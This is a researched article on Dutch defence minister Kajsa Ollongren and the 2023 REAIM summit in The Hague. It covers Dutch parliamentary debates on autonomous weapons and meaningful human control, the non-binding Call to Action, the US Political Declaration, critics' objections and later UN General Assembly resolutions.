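# Kajsa Ollongren and the REAIM summit on responsible military AI

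## Kajsa Ollongren and how the Netherlands came to hold the summit (2019 to January 2023)

Kajsa Ollongren is a Dutch-Swedish politician of the social-liberal party D66 who was minister of defence of the Netherlands from January 2022 to July 2024. In February 2023 she and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, held the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. The summit began a series of meetings about how armed forces may use artificial intelligence, and governments at the summit endorsed a non-binding statement, the Call to Action. Parliament had started the work in 2019 and an earlier cabinet had announced a conference in 2021, so the summit was not Ollongren's idea, and she shared the preparation with Hoekstra throughout. Her own views are clearer in what she told parliament about the weapons the Dutch armed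 forces needed and the control people had to keep over them.

Ollongren was born in Leiden in 1967 and studied history in Amsterdam and public administration in Paris. She joined the Ministry of Economic Affairs in 1992, worked on Central and Eastern Europe and later on European integration, and rose to deputy director-general. In 2007 she moved to the prime minister's department, the Ministry of General Affairs, and was its secretary-general, the highest civil servant, from 2011 to 2014. She then entered politics as an alderwoman in Amsterdam and was acting mayor for a few weeks in October 2017. That same month she became interior minister and deputy prime minister under Mark Rutte. On 10 January 2022, about six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, she succeeded Henk Kamp as defence minister. She has since held posts in the European Union.

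### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already own weapons that meet or come close to this definition. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system can both operate with a great deal of autonomy while their crews supervise. The Dutch government uses the term "fully autonomous weapon system" only for weapons outside meaningful human control, and calls the others partially autonomous.

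The central standard is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use enough to be accountable for it. States disagree about whether a person must approve each attack, be able to call it off, or only set the conditions beforehand. Decision-support systems raise a related problem. They analyse data and recommend actions, such as which targets to attack, but a person formally decides, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover them.

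International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighting parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate. Those duties fall on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack, which is the main legal reason for wanting human judgement in the process. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and since 2017 in a group of governmental experts. That group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a result. The convention's December 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to work towards any form of regulation, although most states wanted to negotiate a legal instrument, according to *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign against autonomous weapons.

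### From the Koopmans motion to a conference on AI

The summit goes back to an April 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, about the American and Russian announcements that they would leave the INF treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. In that debate, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) argued in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* that new technology was producing weapons that were cheaper and easier to make, could kill on an unprecedented scale, and were not covered by any non-proliferation treaty. They called on the government to work with like-minded countries for a treaty or other binding international rules on such "potential weapons of mass destruction", as far-reaching and as widely supported as possible. The motion does not mention AI. On 14 May, every parliamentary group except Forum voor Democratie voted for it (Tweede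 Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag*, 2019).

Stef Blok, then foreign minister, did not want such a treaty. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), he argued that existing international law was sufficient for the time being, that new technologies were too diverse for one general treaty, and that extra rules could hold back useful civilian applications. Koopmans kept pressing the issue with a budget amendment that paid for more staff. Blok (2021) then told MPs in *Antwoord van minister Blok* that the cabinet intended to hold an international conference that year and launch an arms-control initiative there on one or a few technologies, such as drone swarms and robotics.

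The conference was postponed and its subject changed. On 11 October 2021 Ben Knapen, by then foreign minister, announced in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) that a conference on military AI was planned for late 2022. Knapen wanted countries to take a concrete step towards international agreements on norms for military AI, within existing law. He also wanted companies and research institutes to take part, because most AI development is civilian, and stressed keeping the Dutch technological edge. He left the final decision about the conference's aims to the next cabinet.

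Ollongren therefore inherited a conference with a subject and a rough date, and with its goals still open. She and Hoekstra filled these in on 8 July 2022, in the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). The conference would take place in early 2023 and deal with AI in military operations, meaning the use of force and the steps and decisions that lead up to it. That covered weapons, but also decision support and data analysis. The ministers chose three themes:

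- the technology itself, including its reliability, predictability, explainability and biases in its data;
- responsible deployment and use in practice;
- the legal and other frameworks that could govern it.

They had begun closer talks with 17 countries about a possible political result and ruled out using the conference to make decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

The goal was now a joint international agenda on the responsible development and use of military AI, agreed with as many countries as possible. The ministers presented this as carrying out the Koopmans motion, but Koopmans had asked for binding rules, and an agenda would not be binding. However, the major military powers showed little interest in binding rules in 2022, and a looser text had a better chance of bringing in countries outside the usual like-minded group.

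### The new position on autonomous weapons

Alongside the summit plans, the Netherlands had a separate policy on autonomous weapons, based on joint advice from two standing government advisory bodies, one on international affairs (AIV, its Dutch initials) and one on public international law (CAVV). In 2016 the cabinet adopted their first report on the subject, including its working definition, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching pre-programmed characteristics, after people have decided to deploy it, and that no human can stop once the attack is under way.

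Such a weapon could still count as being under meaningful human control. The cabinet explained why in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), using NATO's six-phase procedure for choosing and attacking targets. In the first five phases, people settle the mandate and the rules of engagement, pick the target and the weapon, and estimate the harm to civilians. The weapon goes into action at the end of phase five. In phase six, people assess the result and account for it. If people had enough control before and after, the weapon could in principle select and attack targets autonomously in between. The advisers called this human control in the "wider loop". In answer to a question from the Socialist Party (SP), the cabinet said people did not have to be in control at the moment of selection and attack.

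The Dutch peace organisation PAX, in *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016), called the definition far too broad and therefore meaningless. D66, then in opposition, raised with the cabinet PAX's point that pre-programmed criteria can quickly go out of date in a changing battle. The cabinet replied that a commander who foresaw such changes would not use the weapon, and that with the technology of the time it could be used lawfully in very few situations. That answer relies heavily on the commander's foresight. The cabinet also rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance but considered a moratorium on developing them unfeasible. In the CCW, it wanted an expert group with a mandate to discuss, not to negotiate.

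The advisers reported again in December 2021. According to the AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021), the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were actively developing autonomous weapons. The advisers argued that the Netherlands needed partially autonomous weapons because these are generally faster, more precise and safer than weapons without autonomous features, and because nobody can react in time to a hypersonic missile. But they also warned that some states and armed groups would misuse the technology, and that its spread would probably lower the threshold for using force. Their ten recommendations included actively pursuing a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulating the rest on the basis of meaningful human control.

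In *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) accepted most of this and called their reply the new basis of Dutch policy. They fully adopted the recommendation for a ban and named a new protocol to the CCW as one possible route. They sorted the countries in the debate into four groups, from those content with existing law to those wanting a wide ban. The Netherlands, they wrote, had long belonged to the second group, which wanted the law clarified but would not commit to prohibitions. Their new position matches that of the third group, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and obligations for the permissible ones. The cabinet was now promising to work for a prohibition, a real shift from 2016, when it had thought even a moratorium out of reach.

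The ministers attached conditions, though. The definition had to be narrow enough to exclude the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, but wide enough to have a practical effect. All states that were actively developing autonomous weapons should join. Dutch forces and their allies had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use. The advisers saw the ban mainly as a way to spell out existing legal rules, so it would largely cover weapons that nobody could lawfully use anyway. Its value would lie in getting states to agree on which weapons those are.

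Hoekstra and Ollongren still declined to adopt a definition of human control. They accepted the advisers' criteria as a good basis for regulation: the type of target, how long the weapon operates and over what area, the circumstances, and the interaction between person and machine. The control required would depend on the situation, with different limits for a missile approaching over open sea than for a chaotic fight in a crowded city. They adopted only part of the advice on legal reviews of new weapons, refusing mandatory full publication and citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They also promised to look further into stricter state liability.

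Hoekstra and Ollongren also defended staying within the CCW. Campaigners pointed to landmines and cluster munitions, where states had left the slow-moving CCW and written treaties elsewhere. The two ministers doubted that a treaty without the major military powers could work, and pointed out that all the relevant countries belonged to the CCW and had endorsed eleven guiding principles there in 2019.

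### The committee debate of 5 October 2022

MPs questioned both ministers on the new position that autumn. Four MPs attended (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022), and most of the argument was about where to seek a ban and with whom.

Jasper van Dijk of the SP, who also spoke for the Labour Party, wanted a treaty that banned fully autonomous weapons and regulated the others. Russia could veto such a treaty in the CCW, so he proposed pursuing it elsewhere if necessary, with countries such as Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico, and putting the subject on the agenda of the February conference. Salima Belhaj of D66, Ollongren's party, had published a policy paper on autonomous weapons in 2021. She said that the CCW had shown it could not produce results and that the Netherlands should start a parallel process with willing countries. She also asked whether the armed forces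 should wait to use autonomous weapons until they had worked out how to maintain meaningful human control in practice.

The other two MPs argued in the opposite direction. Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats asked how ethical it was to leave a country vulnerable while others invested in these weapons, or to send soldiers where machines could go. He would accept a treaty, but only together with NATO, and he wanted to allow autonomous air defence because people cannot fend off a large drone swarm unaided. Peter Valstar of the liberal-conservative VVD demanded verification that would bind adversaries too, and he did not want the Netherlands to take positions that lacked broad support in NATO.

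Hoekstra, answering questions about the diplomacy, said a ban made sense only if nearly every country joined and others could check compliance, and that the UN and the CCW were the place for that. He warned MPs not to expect much of the conference, which would not come close to solving the problem. He also did not accept the Red Cross's proposed rule that autonomous weapons should never target people. He said the law of war already distinguished combatants from others and the Netherlands should keep to that distinction.

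Ollongren left the question of a treaty to him, and when Van Dijk asked her about it directly, she said only that she fully agreed with her colleague. She argued that technology advances whether the Netherlands likes it or not. The armed forces did not have to adopt all of it, she said, but they had to understand it, and failing to invest was itself a security risk. She said that defence against very fast weapons had to be partly autonomous, and she expected everyone to welcome other uses, such as clearing sea mines and surgical robots for wounded soldiers. She also warned that an enemy could hack a system, that it could fail technically, and that in theory it could come to choose and attack targets beyond human control. Systems of that last kind did not yet exist, she said, but people were working on them.

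To address these dangers, she wanted human control to be the starting point in research and development, before any purchase. New weapons then had to undergo a legal review before the armed forces could use them, and soldiers needed training with them. In her view, any ban needed the widest possible support and could not cover existing systems such as the Patriot.

She was less precise about when a weapon is no longer under human control. She said the Netherlands had practically no weapons that fell under the definition of autonomous systems, and gave the Goalkeeper as an example of a gun that did not. Its operators decide where to point it and whether it may respond automatically, and they can stop it. That is more control than the 2016 position had required, under which a weapon could be acceptable even if nobody could halt its attack. But she did not say that all weapons had to allow this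 much control. This mattered for loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Her ministry's legal advisory committee had distinguished a type that attacks only on a human order, a type that picks and attacks targets itself while a person may still be able to intervene, and a type that does so with no possibility of intervention. It had fewer legal and ethical objections to the first. Ollongren called the advice useful and promised to take it into account, but did not rule out the other two.

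Belhaj wanted the government to report on partially autonomous weapons in its "Article 100 letters", which inform parliament about military missions under the constitution. *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s.* (Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues, 2021) had already asked for this. Ollongren was sympathetic, but the only practical result Belhaj got was a promise to look into it and report back in the letter about the summit.

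### The December motion and the last preparations

Van Dijk had heard nothing new and brought the matter to the full chamber on 22 December 2022. Van Dijk and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 proposed a motion asking the government to work urgently with like-minded states for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW". Hoekstra advised MPs to vote against it. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the exchange, *Autonome wapens*, Hoekstra called a ban on all autonomous weapons unwise and, at that moment, unfeasible. The motion sought a ban only on fully autonomous weapons, which the cabinet had itself adopted as a goal in June, so the disagreement was over going outside the CCW. The chamber rejected the motion the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) shows that D66, Ollongren's party, voted for it, against the advice of the cabinet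 in which she was defence minister.

On 26 January 2023, Ollongren and Hoekstra sent parliament the final plans in the Dutch government's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023). They answered yes to Belhaj's question, saying that whenever the cabinet decided to use a partially autonomous weapon on a mission under Article 100, it would discuss the weapon in the letter about that mission. South Korea had agreed to co-host the summit after the Dutch approached it. The two Dutch ministries described their joint task as putting the risks of military AI on the international agenda while promoting its responsible development and use. They did not specify which ministry would do what, though in October Hoekstra had taken the international politics and Ollongren the needs of the armed forces.

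The ministers now put more emphasis on AI outside weapons. They expected AI to be largely decisive for data analysis, decision support, and intelligence and reconnaissance. The programme allowed for discussion of drone swarms and of AI in nuclear command and control. It also included an academic forum led by Delft University of Technology and a hall where companies would demonstrate their systems. The speakers included Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. The cabinet hoped to close the summit with an international statement and to use the outcome to start a dialogue about the importance of international agreements on military AI.

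## The Hague summit of February 2023: speeches, Call to Action and criticism

The international statement that the cabinet had hoped for came at the end of the summit's second day. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, including 80 national delegations, came to the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, according to a letter to parliament of 23 June from Ollongren and Hoekstra, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend, according to Sterling's Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023). They did invite China. Dutch officials regarded it as a key player in AI, according to AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023).

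Most of the programme was open to the public. Outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 breakout sessions, which covered subjects such as gender bias, cyber defence, and AI and space. A fictional film about AI in data analysis and reconnaissance introduced the plenary panels. In one scene, a character says there is a fair chance of data bias, and another confirms it. Companies demonstrated robot dogs while Amnesty International asked visitors to sign a petition against killer robots, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). On the second day, the governments, many represented by ministers, also met behind closed doors.

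### What the two ministers said

Hoekstra was much more visible than his co-host, Ollongren. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced in January that both ministers would host the plenary opening. Hoekstra gave the opening speech, but Ollongren spent at least part of that day in Brussels, where she signed NATO agreements on buying equipment together, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *A look at the Defence news 13*.

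Ollongren spoke at the closing plenary. No full text of her remarks appears to have been published, although the government put recordings of the plenary sessions on YouTube. She does not speak in the official *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023). In their June letter, the two ministers summarised her remarks in one sentence, writing that she welcomed the broad support for the Call to Action and stressed the importance of AI for an effective and relevant defence organisation.

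She made her argument more fully in a statement that the Dutch government published at the end of the summit. She called AI "of crucial importance" to future armed forces. With the right frameworks and laws, she said, it would make operations and logistics simpler and more efficient and allow faster, better-informed decisions. Those decisions would protect Dutch troops and could also "limit harm and casualties to the greatest extent possible". She said the Netherlands would keep working with the EU, NATO, NGOs, researchers and companies to use AI responsibly, and called this an investment in freedom.

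In the statement, Ollongren gives no example of harm that AI might cause, although in October she had warned MPs about hacking and technical failure. She also treats speed and good information as if they came together. They often do, for instance when software sorts through more images than analysts could. But if a commander uses the speed to approve more attacks in the same period, people have less time to check each one, and the benefit to civilians may disappear. Whether AI limits casualties therefore depends heavily on the frameworks that she named as a condition.

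Hoekstra sounded more anxious in his speeches. He opened the summit with three sentences about the promise and risks of military AI, then revealed that ChatGPT had written them. In *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* (2023), he recalled that governments had banned expanding bullets and chemical and biological weapons only after people had suffered from them. This time, he argued, governments could act first, because AI "has not been unleashed on the battlefield". That claim was already doubtful, because Ukraine was using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting, as Sterling noted in his report on the summit.

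In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table* (2023), Hoekstra offered a precedent for acting early, reminding his colleagues that in 1995 states had agreed to stop blinding laser weapons before anyone deployed them. But he said the effort on AI had to be "very different from traditional arms control", because a blinding laser has one terrible purpose, while AI is code that is neither good nor evil. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), he described the task as risk management.

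The distinction holds for AI in general but is less convincing for weapons that select and attack people outside meaningful human control, which can be described and prohibited much as the lasers were. The laser ban is a protocol to the CCW, and in June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren named a new CCW protocol as one possible way to ban fully autonomous weapons.

### The Call to Action

REAIM's Call to Action has a short preamble and 25 points. Points 1 to 16 set out what the endorsers recognise about military AI. They accept that it could reduce harm to civilians and that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" its consequences. They affirm that armed forces should handle data lawfully and that soldiers should understand the limits of the systems they use, including possible bias. They also want developing countries to share in the benefits and the discussion.

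In points 17 to 25, the endorsers invite states to build up knowledge, exchange good practices and write national strategies. They ask researchers to study how people and machines work together and to propose practical solutions. They also ask companies to share good practices, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. The governments use mild verbs throughout (invite, encourage, welcome and support) and declare themselves "committed" only to continuing the global dialogue.

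Four of the points show how far the agreement went.

In point 6, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and promise to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable" for them. This covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. But responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a state can hold a commander accountable for an attack even if that commander had no realistic chance to understand or stop it. The Call does not use the term "meaningful human control", which refers to a standard meant to prevent that situation.

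In point 8 of the Call to Action, the endorsers say that adopting AI too slowly may put an armed force at a military disadvantage, while adopting it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm. Ollongren had already raised the first risk in parliament, where she called a failure to invest a security risk. The endorsers propose only to exchange more lessons about reducing risk, and they offer no test for when a system is ready. Each government must therefore weigh the two risks itself, and one that fears a rival has reason to worry more about being late.

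In point 12 of the Call to Action, the endorsers stress the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This clause may mean that designers must allow for tired or hurried operators, who provide little real oversight, or it may excuse weaker oversight wherever people are too slow. Courthouse News took it as a caveat and compared it with remarks by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who told the summit that a human always has to make the decision and then added that there were exceptions.

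**National strategies (point 19).** The Call invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. The Netherlands already had a defence strategy for data science and AI. The Call sets no minimum content, so a strategy that hardly limits the armed forces would satisfy the request. Wichuta Teeratanabodee, an analyst at a Singapore research institute, suggested that governments could have promised to draw up roadmaps and used the next summit to check progress. In her commentary, *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023), she also criticised the Call for treating logistics software and killer robots alike, although they pose very different risks.

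The Call contains no ban, verification system or deadline. The word "weapon" does not appear in it. The endorsers refer to international law without naming international humanitarian law, and they do not define AI or responsible use. In his opening speech, Hoekstra had said that governments needed to settle what AI is, and who is responsible for its actions, before they could set common standards. The endorsers left that work to a Global Commission, which the hosts announced at the summit.

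### How many countries endorsed it

Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call to Action. On 16 February, Hoekstra told the closing session that more than 60 had, and Reuters reported the same number. Courthouse News counted 60, with 20 other attending countries not endorsing it. In March, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57. Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament "almost 60" in April and "more than 50" in June.

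A total of 57 fits both figures given to parliament, so it is probably the best number for the months after the summit. The higher figure dates from the summit itself, when the list may not have been final. Nobody seems to have explained the difference publicly.

The endorsing countries included the United States, China, Britain and France, all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. The ministers considered the American and Chinese endorsements a particular success. At the summit, China's representative, Jian Tan, opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and asked countries to work through the UN.

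Israel took part but did not endorse the Call. Neither did India, Brazil, South Africa or Austria. Brazil, South Africa and Austria wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, whereas India and Israel opposed even the two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The ministers wrote only that the countries that had still not endorsed the Call had various considerations and that the Netherlands would keep involving them.

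### The American Political Declaration

The United States launched its own text at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented it as a response to the summit. Like the Call to Action, it is non-binding, and neither document refers to the other.

The US political declaration is more specific than the Call to Action about what armed forces should do. It has 12 guidelines, while the Call has no comparable list. As Just Security summarised them, they cover legal reviews, safeguards, systems that people can understand, and appropriate levels of human judgement. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and endorsing states should put these practices into effect and describe publicly how they are doing so.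 A government could still decide for itself what level of judgement is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch challenged Washington to define the word.

The State Department revised the declaration in November 2023, reducing the 12 guidelines to 10 measures and broadening the legal language. The February version, the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), requires in its opening paragraph that the use of AI in armed conflict respect international humanitarian law. The revised version, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, first requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law and then adds the duties that apply in armed conflict. The revision also came with a working description of AI, which the Call still lacks.

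More governments backed the revised text, including Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed it by late November 2023. By March 2024 there were 54. That month the United States hosted the first plenary meeting, where the endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria among the countries due to chair them (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Austria was willing to work on voluntary measures even though it wanted a ban and had stayed out of the Call.

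The declaration's present status is unclear. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States refused to join a different text, the declaration of the third REAIM summit, in February 2026. The refusal makes continued American leadership on such texts less certain, though it does not amount to withdrawing the United States' own declaration.

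### What the critics objected to

Critics' first complaint was that nobody could enforce the Call. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that it let states develop military AI however they saw fit, as long as they could call the result responsible. She told Courthouse News that the additional language made it less clear how to reach a binding instrument. This second complaint is more serious, because a weak text may still be a harmless first step unless governments use it to avoid a treaty.

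In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), the campaign Stop Killer Robots called both the Call to Action and the US declaration vague and accused their sponsors of resisting the growing support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It judged the declaration a step backwards even for the United States, which had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and South Korea in a written proposal at UN talks that recognised the need to prohibit some autonomous weapons. The declaration contains no prohibition.

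At the summit in The Hague, Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International called for binding rules to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction and said that states had to prohibit certain kinds. The Call to Action included none of this. A week later, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and agreed in the Belén Communiqué that it was urgent to negotiate a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations.

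A more basic objection concerned the phrase "responsible AI". Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, which grew out of a panel at the summit, traces the idea to an assumption that military AI is here to stay and the only open question is how to use it. Everyone can agree to be responsible because each government decides what the word means. Elke Schwarz, one of the speakers, wanted governments to consider when they should not use AI at all, especially in decisions about life and death. Russell asked whether armed forces would use it responsibly and argued that, if not, states needed binding rules. Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the arms manufacturer Saab, also wanted more guidance, telling a plenary session that international humanitarian law was "not precise enough" about responsibility.

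Critics also objected to how the Call was drafted. Teeratanabodee pointed out that companies and NGOs had no part in writing a document that repeatedly praised their involvement. Stop Killer Robots objected that the hosts presented the Call at the closing ceremony, too late for participants to discuss it properly. The ministers said the text drew on 18 months of consultations with a group of countries and on conversations with business, academics and civil society. Their account and Teeratanabodee's can both be true, since the hosts could consult these groups without letting them draft the text.

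Some experts at the summit doubted that a treaty was the right tool. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, argued that AI developed too fast for treaties to keep up and that civilian and military uses were hard to separate. She favoured additional export controls. Her argument is strongest against a treaty covering all military AI, but the campaigners mostly wanted a narrower one on weapons and human control over them.

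### The government's reply

Hoekstra and Ollongren had set out part of their answer before the summit, in a July 2022 letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022). In it, they presented the conference as a way to balance the risks of AI against the armed forces' need for it, and ruled out making decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

Four days after the summit, Alexander Hammelburg, the D66 MP who had co-sponsored the December motion, asked ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. They replied in April 2023 that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to put military AI higher on the political agenda and contribute to stronger regulation over time (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2023).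 They saw little support for negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and repeated their doubts about a treaty without the major military powers. In June they added that REAIM dealt with far more than weapons, so it went beyond the mandate of the CCW expert group and was not an alternative to it. Their eventual aim was international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing law.

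The ministers were right to look beyond autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons would not cover software that recommends a hundred targets to an officer who approves them all, while the Call at least addresses responsibility for such decisions. The ministers also brought the United States and China into the same process, which they could hardly have done with a treaty text.

The summit's broad agenda does not explain why the Call omits weapons. The summit had a breakout session on AI in autonomous weapon systems, and the ministers always counted weapons among its subjects. The endorsers could have stated that some autonomous weapons can never be used lawfully and still left all negotiations to the CCW. The United States and South Korea, the co-host, had already accepted in UN talks that some of these weapons should be prohibited. Such a statement might have lost the hosts some endorsements,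 perhaps China's. The ministers preferred a longer list of endorsers, and then told Hammelburg that the number of delegations and participants showed they had amply achieved their goal. Attendance is a fair measure of attention, but it is little evidence of whether any armed force will act differently.

The critics' prediction that voluntary texts would hold back a treaty was also hard to test in 2023. The summit did no obvious immediate damage to treaty efforts. The Costa Rica meeting went ahead, and Opinio Juris described the CCW expert group's March session as more constructive than earlier ones. If governments did use the Call or the American declaration as a reason not to negotiate, it would take years to become clear.

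The ministers answered the objection about "responsible AI" less fully. They said people must keep enough judgement over the use of autonomous weapons to comply with international law, but they did not say which uses would be irresponsible in the much larger field of military AI that they had put on the agenda. Ollongren had promised fewer casualties if the right frameworks and legislation were in place, but the governments in The Hague had so far agreed only to keep discussing them.

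## Dutch policy on autonomous weapons and drones after the summit (2023 to 2024)

Hammelburg's seven parliamentary questions of 20 February 2023 were mainly about autonomous weapons, and only one was about why the summit had not aimed for a ban. Two weeks earlier António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had urged the General Assembly to set international limits on these weapons. Hammelburg asked what the ministers had done since making a ban on fully autonomous weapons a Dutch goal in June 2022, and what had become of their promise to seek international consensus on meaningful human control.

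States still disagreed about most of what a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to settle. In their answers of 11 April, printed in Hammelburg and colleagues, Hoekstra and Ollongren listed disagreements over the definition of an autonomous weapon system, the line between full and partial autonomy, what meaningful human control involves and whether to use that term at all, and whether a ban was needed. The ministers nevertheless saw opportunities in the CCW expert group, where Dutch diplomats pointed out what competing proposals had in common and tried to form the broadest possible coalitions. The Netherlands had also been one of 70 countries behind a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in autumn 2022, and it took part in the Costa Rica conference a week after the summit.

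Finally, Hammelburg asked whether they would argue harder for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They replied that they were already working for a ban, but only on autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law, and for regulation of the rest.

In March, the defence committee of the Tweede Kamer asked the ministers to cover autonomous weapons in their report on the summit. They did so in the letter of 23 June 2023, restating the Dutch government's April position and citing it in a footnote. The ministers wrote that armed forces must always use weapons with autonomous features in accordance with international law, and that people must therefore retain their judgement when using them. The Netherlands would pursue both the ban and the regulation through the UN. This two-tier approach remained the Dutch position for the rest of Ollongren's time in office.

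### From control to judgement

In the January letter about the summit plans, the Dutch government had called meaningful human control "essential" to the discussion of autonomous weapons. Five months later the ministers left the term out and wrote about human judgement instead.

Control suggests that a person can affect what a weapon does, perhaps until it strikes. Judgement can be complete before launch, once a commander has weighed the target, the area and the danger to civilians, even if nobody can call the weapon back. The June wording therefore leaves room for weapons that a strict reading of meaningful human control would exclude. But the Dutch reading had never been that strict, since the "wider loop" of 2016 already left room for them.

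More importantly, the Netherlands changed what it wanted to ban. In June 2022 it wanted to ban weapons outside meaningful human control, and in 2023 it wanted to ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The Dutch advisers had treated these as largely the same weapons, but a government that trusts machines more may not. In November 2023 one delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human operators and make errors less likely, according to the verbatim record (UN General Assembly, 2023). If that is correct, such a weapon might comply with the law without meaningful human control, and a ban on unlawful weapons would not cover it.

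The committee also heard the opposite view, that even if an algorithm could work out what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. A ban based on control can accommodate that objection, but one based solely on lawfulness can do so only if states first agree that the law itself requires a human decision.

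Most of the evidence still points to a change of phrasing. The ministers had explained in April that states could not agree on what "meaningful human control" meant, so a proposal built on the term would have started with a dispute over its definition. In the June letter they cited their 2022 reply to the advisers as the cabinet's position and did not announce a new one. The defence ministry also kept the old term for its own forces, in its long-term plans for AI and in the army's policy on unmanned systems. "Human judgement" was closer to the language of the American Political Declaration, which probably made it more useful for building coalitions. The risk is that phrasing chosen for negotiations can end up in a treaty, where governments that never shared the Dutch understanding of it would interpret it for themselves.

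### Two votes in the General Assembly

On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. It addressed military AI more broadly in a separate resolution later. The Assembly asked Guterres to gather governments' views and report by September 2024, and it put autonomous weapons on its provisional agenda for that year. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed this because every UN member can take part in the Assembly and states could discuss matters there that they had neglected elsewhere, such as ethics, human rights, proliferation and the risk of an arms race.

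The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions and 26 countries not voting. The Netherlands almost certainly voted in favour. The resolution's preamble acknowledges the "important contribution" of several conferences, including the summit in The Hague and the meetings in Costa Rica and Luxembourg. The Costa Rica meeting had called for a binding treaty, while the Call to Action from The Hague had not mentioned weapons.

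The General Assembly adopted the second resolution, 79/62, on 2 December 2024, five months after Ollongren left office. It called for informal talks in New York in 2025, which non-governmental organisations could also attend, Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. These were the first such talks under a General Assembly mandate to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

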